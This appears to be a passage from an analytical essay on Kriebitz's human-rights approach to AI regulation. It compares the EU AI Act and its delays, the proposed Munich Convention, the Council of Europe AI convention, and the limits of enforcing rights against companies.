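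Kriebitz has gradually widened his list of rights. The 2023 brief opens by warning that AI could undermine the rule of law and democratic accountability, although the violations it describes mostly concern individuals and groups. It includes the collective rights of minorities and criticises AI hardware that people with physical impairments cannot use. In their 2025 paper on culture and development, Kriebitz and colleagues also defend the right of communities to preserve and pass on their heritage, and the right to development, which belongs to peoples as well as individuals. The right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986, includes a fair distribution of the benefits of development.

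This is a substantive answer to the charge of individualism, and courts and commissions can apply such rights. In a decision published in 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated the right to development of the Endorois, a community it had evicted to create a game reserve. But this finding, too, was against a state. Kriebitz and colleagues also acknowledge that states have long contested the right to development, much more than cultural rights. By adding collective rights, Kriebitz covers more of the harm that AI can do but loses some of the clarity that was supposed to distinguish human rights from ethics.

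### A Western standard?

In 2020, Kriebitz and Lütge still associated human rights with Western civilisation. That is an awkward way to describe a standard meant for the whole world, and it helps governments that dismiss human rights as foreign interference. By 2025, Kriebitz was writing with co-authors from South Africa, Lebanon, South Korea and the African Union, among others. Their paper cites the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which protects both culture and development, and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

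History partly supports the newer account. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union. But most of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. More countries contributed to the 1966 covenants, after many colonies had become independent. Prabhakaran and colleagues admit that Western states have sometimes used human rights for their own political ends, but people have also invoked them against colonial rule and, during the Arab Spring, against their own governments.

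Their main argument, which doesn't depend on who wrote the texts, is that a global AI system will embody some set of values, and developers who don't choose them openly will probably build in their own. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore look for an "overlapping consensus", a set of values that people can accept for different reasons. They find support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. A Muslim and a Kantian, for example, can agree that torture is wrong without agreeing on why. Human rights then serve as a baseline, and communities can add their own values. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020) argues that a human rights approach to AI also has to consider cultural values, for both philosophical and practical reasons.

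The overlapping consensus defends human rights well, but it defends Kriebitz's tests less well, because they start from individual self-determination. Someone who supports human rights for religious or communal reasons need not accept that starting point, or agree that an individual's consent is normally decisive.

Suppose a member of an indigenous community lets a company train a music generator on the community's traditional songs, and the elders object. Under the 2020 rules, the company would first ask who has consented, and that member has. But if the songs belong to the community's heritage, as the 2025 paper suggests, one member's consent isn't enough. The company then has to find out who can speak for the community and what happens if its members disagree.

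## From EU regulation to a proposed treaty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on companies that build or use AI. It is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, the EU's term for the rights in its Charter. Kriebitz criticised a draft of the Act in his 2023 brief, and the treaty he now wants would add some of what he found missing.

### How the AI Act turns rights into duties

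The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine AI practices that the law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with some exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public places. These bans spare companies the hardest part of interpreting human rights, because the legislature has already weighed the competing interests. For example, an employer can't argue that emotion recognition is proportionate in its own office.

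Other uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, are legal but high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks to fundamental rights, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it.

Some users must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe:

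- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation then reports the results to a supervisory authority. These duties apply to a bank that automates its lending but not to an ordinary private employer that screens CVs, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list. Article 27 also doesn't specify when a risk is too serious for the organisation to go ahead.

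No company has to carry out such an assessment yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of those rules would have started to apply.

| Rules | When they apply |
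|---|---|
| The first eight bans | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, including the impact assessment | From 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
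| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline current to October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. Their work has already taken longer than passing the law did. The law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets these standards, so technical committees will decide much of what fundamental rights require of a company in practice.

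### Two criticisms of the draft

Kriebitz objected that the draft Act ignored harmless-looking AI used within wider human rights violations, for instance in conflict regions. An army could use ordinary route-planning software to deport people faster. Kriebitz also objected that the draft offered no measures against incentives to violate rights. Companies and governments may have strong reasons, such as profit or power, to use AI to get around their legal obligations.

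As a remedy, Kriebitz proposed connecting the Act to the UN Guiding Principles. He relied on Principle 18, under which companies should look for human rights risks in their own activities and business relationships. The maker of the route planner would then have to ask who was buying it and what they would do with it. Regulators could also use the approach to find "toxic incentives" and close legal loopholes.

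The first criticism still applies to the final Act. A developer of a high-risk system must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the maker of a route planner normally has no such duty. The Act also mainly concerns the European market. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers developers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. But the Act does not stop a European company from exporting a system it could not legally sell at home. EU export controls cover some surveillance technology, though not ordinary software. The profiling of Uyghurs, which Kriebitz has used as an example since 2020, is therefore largely outside the Act.

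His second criticism is weaker now. A company that uses a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that affects its incentives. The Act also partly covers Kriebitz's example, software that finds out whether job applicants belong to a trade union. It bans systems that infer union membership from biometric data, such as a photograph of someone's face. The ban does not cover software that reads social media posts instead, but such software would probably count as a high-risk recruiting tool, and EU data protection law already restricts the use of data about union membership.

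Still, the Act gives developers a new incentive to conclude that their systems pose no significant risk. A developer who reaches this conclusion can avoid most of the duties even if the system's use is on the high-risk list, and the developer is the first to make this judgement.

In 2024 the EU also adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which is close to Kriebitz's remedy. It was to make human rights due diligence compulsory for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In December 2025, before the directive had applied to anyone, EU legislators agreed to raise these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability and postponed compliance to July 2029. The directive still covers the largest technology companies, but it does not cover a start-up that sells recruiting software or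 face recognition.

Even the original directive would have met only part of Kriebitz's demand. It covers a company's suppliers and some of its distributors, but not how customers use the product. A large AI company would have to examine the mine its cobalt comes from, but not the police force that buys its software. Before the cuts, Kriebitz and Corrigan had already found such supply-chain laws too broad and unspecific for AI.

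### What the Munich Convention would require

The Munich Convention would impose duties on states, which would then have to regulate companies. Kriebitz and Corrigan say its main aim is to extend existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones.

States would have to prohibit uses of AI that inherently conflict with human rights or the UN Charter. In the white paper, Kriebitz and Corrigan suggest that these might include AI that incites ethnic hatred, produces non-consensual sexual images or enables misinformation. The last example is dangerous, because a government could call its critics' posts misinformation and cite the treaty when it removes them. Kriebitz and Corrigan admit in a footnote that such terms need careful definition. In the later paper on culture and development, Kriebitz and colleagues also warn that AI regulation could itself become repressive.

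The high-risk areas are health care, employment, education, courts, policing, public administration and critical infrastructure, most of which also appear in the AI Act. Kriebitz's 2023 concern with irreversible decisions reappears, especially where someone's life is at stake. States would also have to address who is liable when AI causes harm.

States would have to ensure that people can opt out of AI systems, understand decisions that affect them, contest those decisions and obtain a remedy. But they would only have to consider a right to be notified of algorithmic decisions and a right to be forgotten. States should have to ensure notification too, because someone who doesn't know that an algorithm rejected her application has no reason to ask for an explanation, let alone contest the decision.

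The white paper also calls for "neurorights", which would protect people from technology that reads or alters their brain activity. Chile amended its constitution for this purpose in 2021. Kriebitz and Corrigan doubt that the existing right to privacy covers brain data. That is a good reason to want a new rule, but it fits less well with their claim that the treaty would mainly extend existing rights.

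The treaty's main addition to EU law would be its coverage of supply chains. The white paper cites discussions at the International Labour Organization that more than 40,000 children work in mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a source of cobalt and copper. It also describes poorly paid data labellers in Kenya who had to look at traumatic material, and protests in Chile and Uruguay over data centres that threatened local drinking water. The AI Act does little for these people because it regulates the finished system.

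Article XII of the draft, which concerns AI used across borders, includes collective rights. As Kriebitz and colleagues describe it, states would have to consider the political, cultural and developmental context of such systems and ensure that AI represents indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities fairly, with their participation and consent.

Kriebitz and colleagues also want poorer countries to have some freedom in how they implement common AI rules. Laws written for digitally advanced societies can be a poor fit for a country with unreliable electricity and few regulators. They point to the Kyoto Protocol, which set different climate duties for richer and poorer states. This flexibility is fair to poorer countries, but it conflicts with the treaty's aim of a common minimum standard. If the duties vary too much, a company can again move its riskiest work to the countries where they are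 lightest.

The most important clause for companies would require states to hold multinationals, including social media providers, accountable for the harm their AI causes anywhere in the world. This would largely address Kriebitz's first criticism of the AI Act. Germany, for example, would have to act against a German company whose software helped a foreign government persecute a minority.

He has nevertheless remained somewhat tentative about binding corporate duties. In the December 2025 paper, Kriebitz and colleagues write that applying companies' responsibilities to AI "might require an underlying binding framework". In their conclusion, they call more firmly for a binding instrument that would translate existing standards, including corporate responsibilities, into the context of AI. They also warn of "AI washing", in which organisations adopt ethical principles without changing their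 systems or business models. This is very close to the charge of ethics washing, which Kriebitz avoided in the 2023 brief.

A special rapporteur, an independent expert appointed by the UN, would monitor the treaty and investigate harm. Kriebitz and Corrigan present this as part of enforcement, but UN special rapporteurs can only investigate, publicise and recommend. The Human Rights Council could also appoint a rapporteur on AI without a treaty.

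### The campaign since 2024

More than 50 experts contributed to the draft after the Munich summit on 16 July 2024. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich published it that autumn and invited comments until the end of the year. According to IEAI's announcement, *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024), the draft did not establish a binding framework and was meant to start a debate.

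In March 2025 the campaigners presented the draft in Geneva at a side event of the UN Human Rights Council. The Council takes no decisions at side events, though Brand (2025), in *International policy dialogue*, calls this one an "official presentation" and a pivotal moment. By August, when the campaigners met again in Stellenbosch, South Africa, the IEAI was describing the text as a draft for a binding international treaty.

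The Stellenbosch meeting's participants included Gambia's ambassador to the UN, the German foreign ministry's coordinator for AI governance, an adviser to the African Union and the chief information officer of the Cherokee Nation. Brand, a legal scholar at Stellenbosch who helped organise the meeting, reports broad agreement on the need for a binding global framework. Participants also wanted it to fit with an emerging African AI convention. But people who accept an invitation to discuss a treaty are likely to favour one, and in their accounts neither organiser names a government that has sponsored the draft.

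In 2026, UN officials took up related ideas. In June the High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on states' duties throughout the life of an AI system. The report's central concept is human rights due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). In September the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports. This helps the campaign, but only states can negotiate a treaty, and there is no sign that they have started on this one.

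### The treaty that already exists

States have already agreed on a treaty about AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States has signed.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention requires states to apply it to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. States must also address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". During the negotiations, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had asked for a stricter duty to protect people from all violations, whether by public or private actors.

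Kriebitz and colleagues object that the existing convention focuses on states and fails to address corporate responsibility. This is only partly fair, because the Munich Convention would also reach companies through states, although it would give states less choice and make them answer for what their companies do abroad. Their complaint that the existing convention lacks collective rights is more convincing.

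They also argue that the United States shows the convention's limits, because it signed the convention and then weakened its own AI rules. But a signature alone does not bind a state to carry out a treaty. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and HaystackID's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) reports that it had not reached this number by early 2026. The EU may help, since the European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the Union join and set out the text in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). If a treaty this flexible has trouble getting five ratifications, a stricter one will probably be harder to ratify.

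A treaty can be useful even if nobody can enforce it directly. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, argues that the convention's principles, such as human dignity, transparency and accountability, can help shape human rights standards. Kriebitz and colleagues mean the same thing when they call their proposed treaty an "interpretative tool". A judge deciding whether an opaque algorithm violated the right to a remedy would have a more specific text to work with.

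### Soft law first?

Yuval Shany, an international lawyer who once chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, also thinks AI needs its own human rights instrument but would start with soft law. Shany worries about overloading existing human rights, which states created for other purposes and which may not capture what is unusual about AI, such as its opacity and its "lack of humanity".

Kriebitz also recommends a non-binding UN resolution as a first step, so he and Shany disagree less about the order of events than about whether existing rights are enough. If Shany is right, a treaty that only extended those rights to AI would leave out some of AI's distinctive harms. Kriebitz partly concedes this by proposing neurorights.

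The best precedent for starting with soft law is the right to a healthy environment. The UN General Assembly recognised it in a non-binding resolution in July 2022. Three years later the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion on climate change, called the right essential for the enjoyment of other human rights. Advisory opinions do not bind states either, but national courts take them seriously. The analogy is limited because more than a hundred countries already protected the environment in their constitutions, and a right to opt out of AI has far less support.

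The attempt to go straight to binding rules for companies has been much slower. In 2014, three years after it endorsed the Guiding Principles, the Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate a treaty on business and human rights. The group's twelfth session was scheduled for October 2026, and Global Policy Forum expected a new draft only after that (*From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making*, 2026). The EU had still not officially joined the talks. The Munich Convention's clause on multinationals would reopen much the same dispute and extend it to AI.

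National governments may be moving faster. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that states were increasingly replacing voluntary AI guidelines with binding legislation. The EU, however, has since postponed and diluted binding rules.

### What a treaty could enforce against a company

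A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if the Munich Convention entered into force without the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, it would not bind either country.

The members could still control access to their own markets, as the EU does under the AI Act. They could fine an American company that sells in their territory, or ban its product. This works well only against a company with customers and assets there. In 2022, France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, €20 million. It added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. The Dutch authority fined the company another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable.

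The EU can use this method without a treaty because few large companies want to lose access to its market. A small country has less leverage, and a treaty would help it most if many members agreed to exclude the same products. Kriebitz and Corrigan make the related argument that regional laws neglect indigenous peoples and the Global South.

Courts in a company's home country can do more, so it matters a great deal which states join the Munich Convention. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal in London allowed 24 migrant workers to sue Dyson companies in England over alleged forced labour at a supplier's factory in Malaysia. In March 2024 an American appeals court had dismissed a case against Apple, Google's parent company, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla over children injured or killed in Congolese cobalt mines. It held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies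 participants in a venture with the mines. The convention is meant to help children like these, but it could not change American law unless the United States joined.

A treaty would be weakest against a company that works for its own government in a country that has not joined. If a Chinese company sells face recognition to the Chinese police, foreign regulators cannot inspect the system, and Uyghurs cannot expect a remedy from a Chinese court. Other states can still cut the company off from their technology without a treaty, as the United States did in October 2019 when it put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies on an export blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang.
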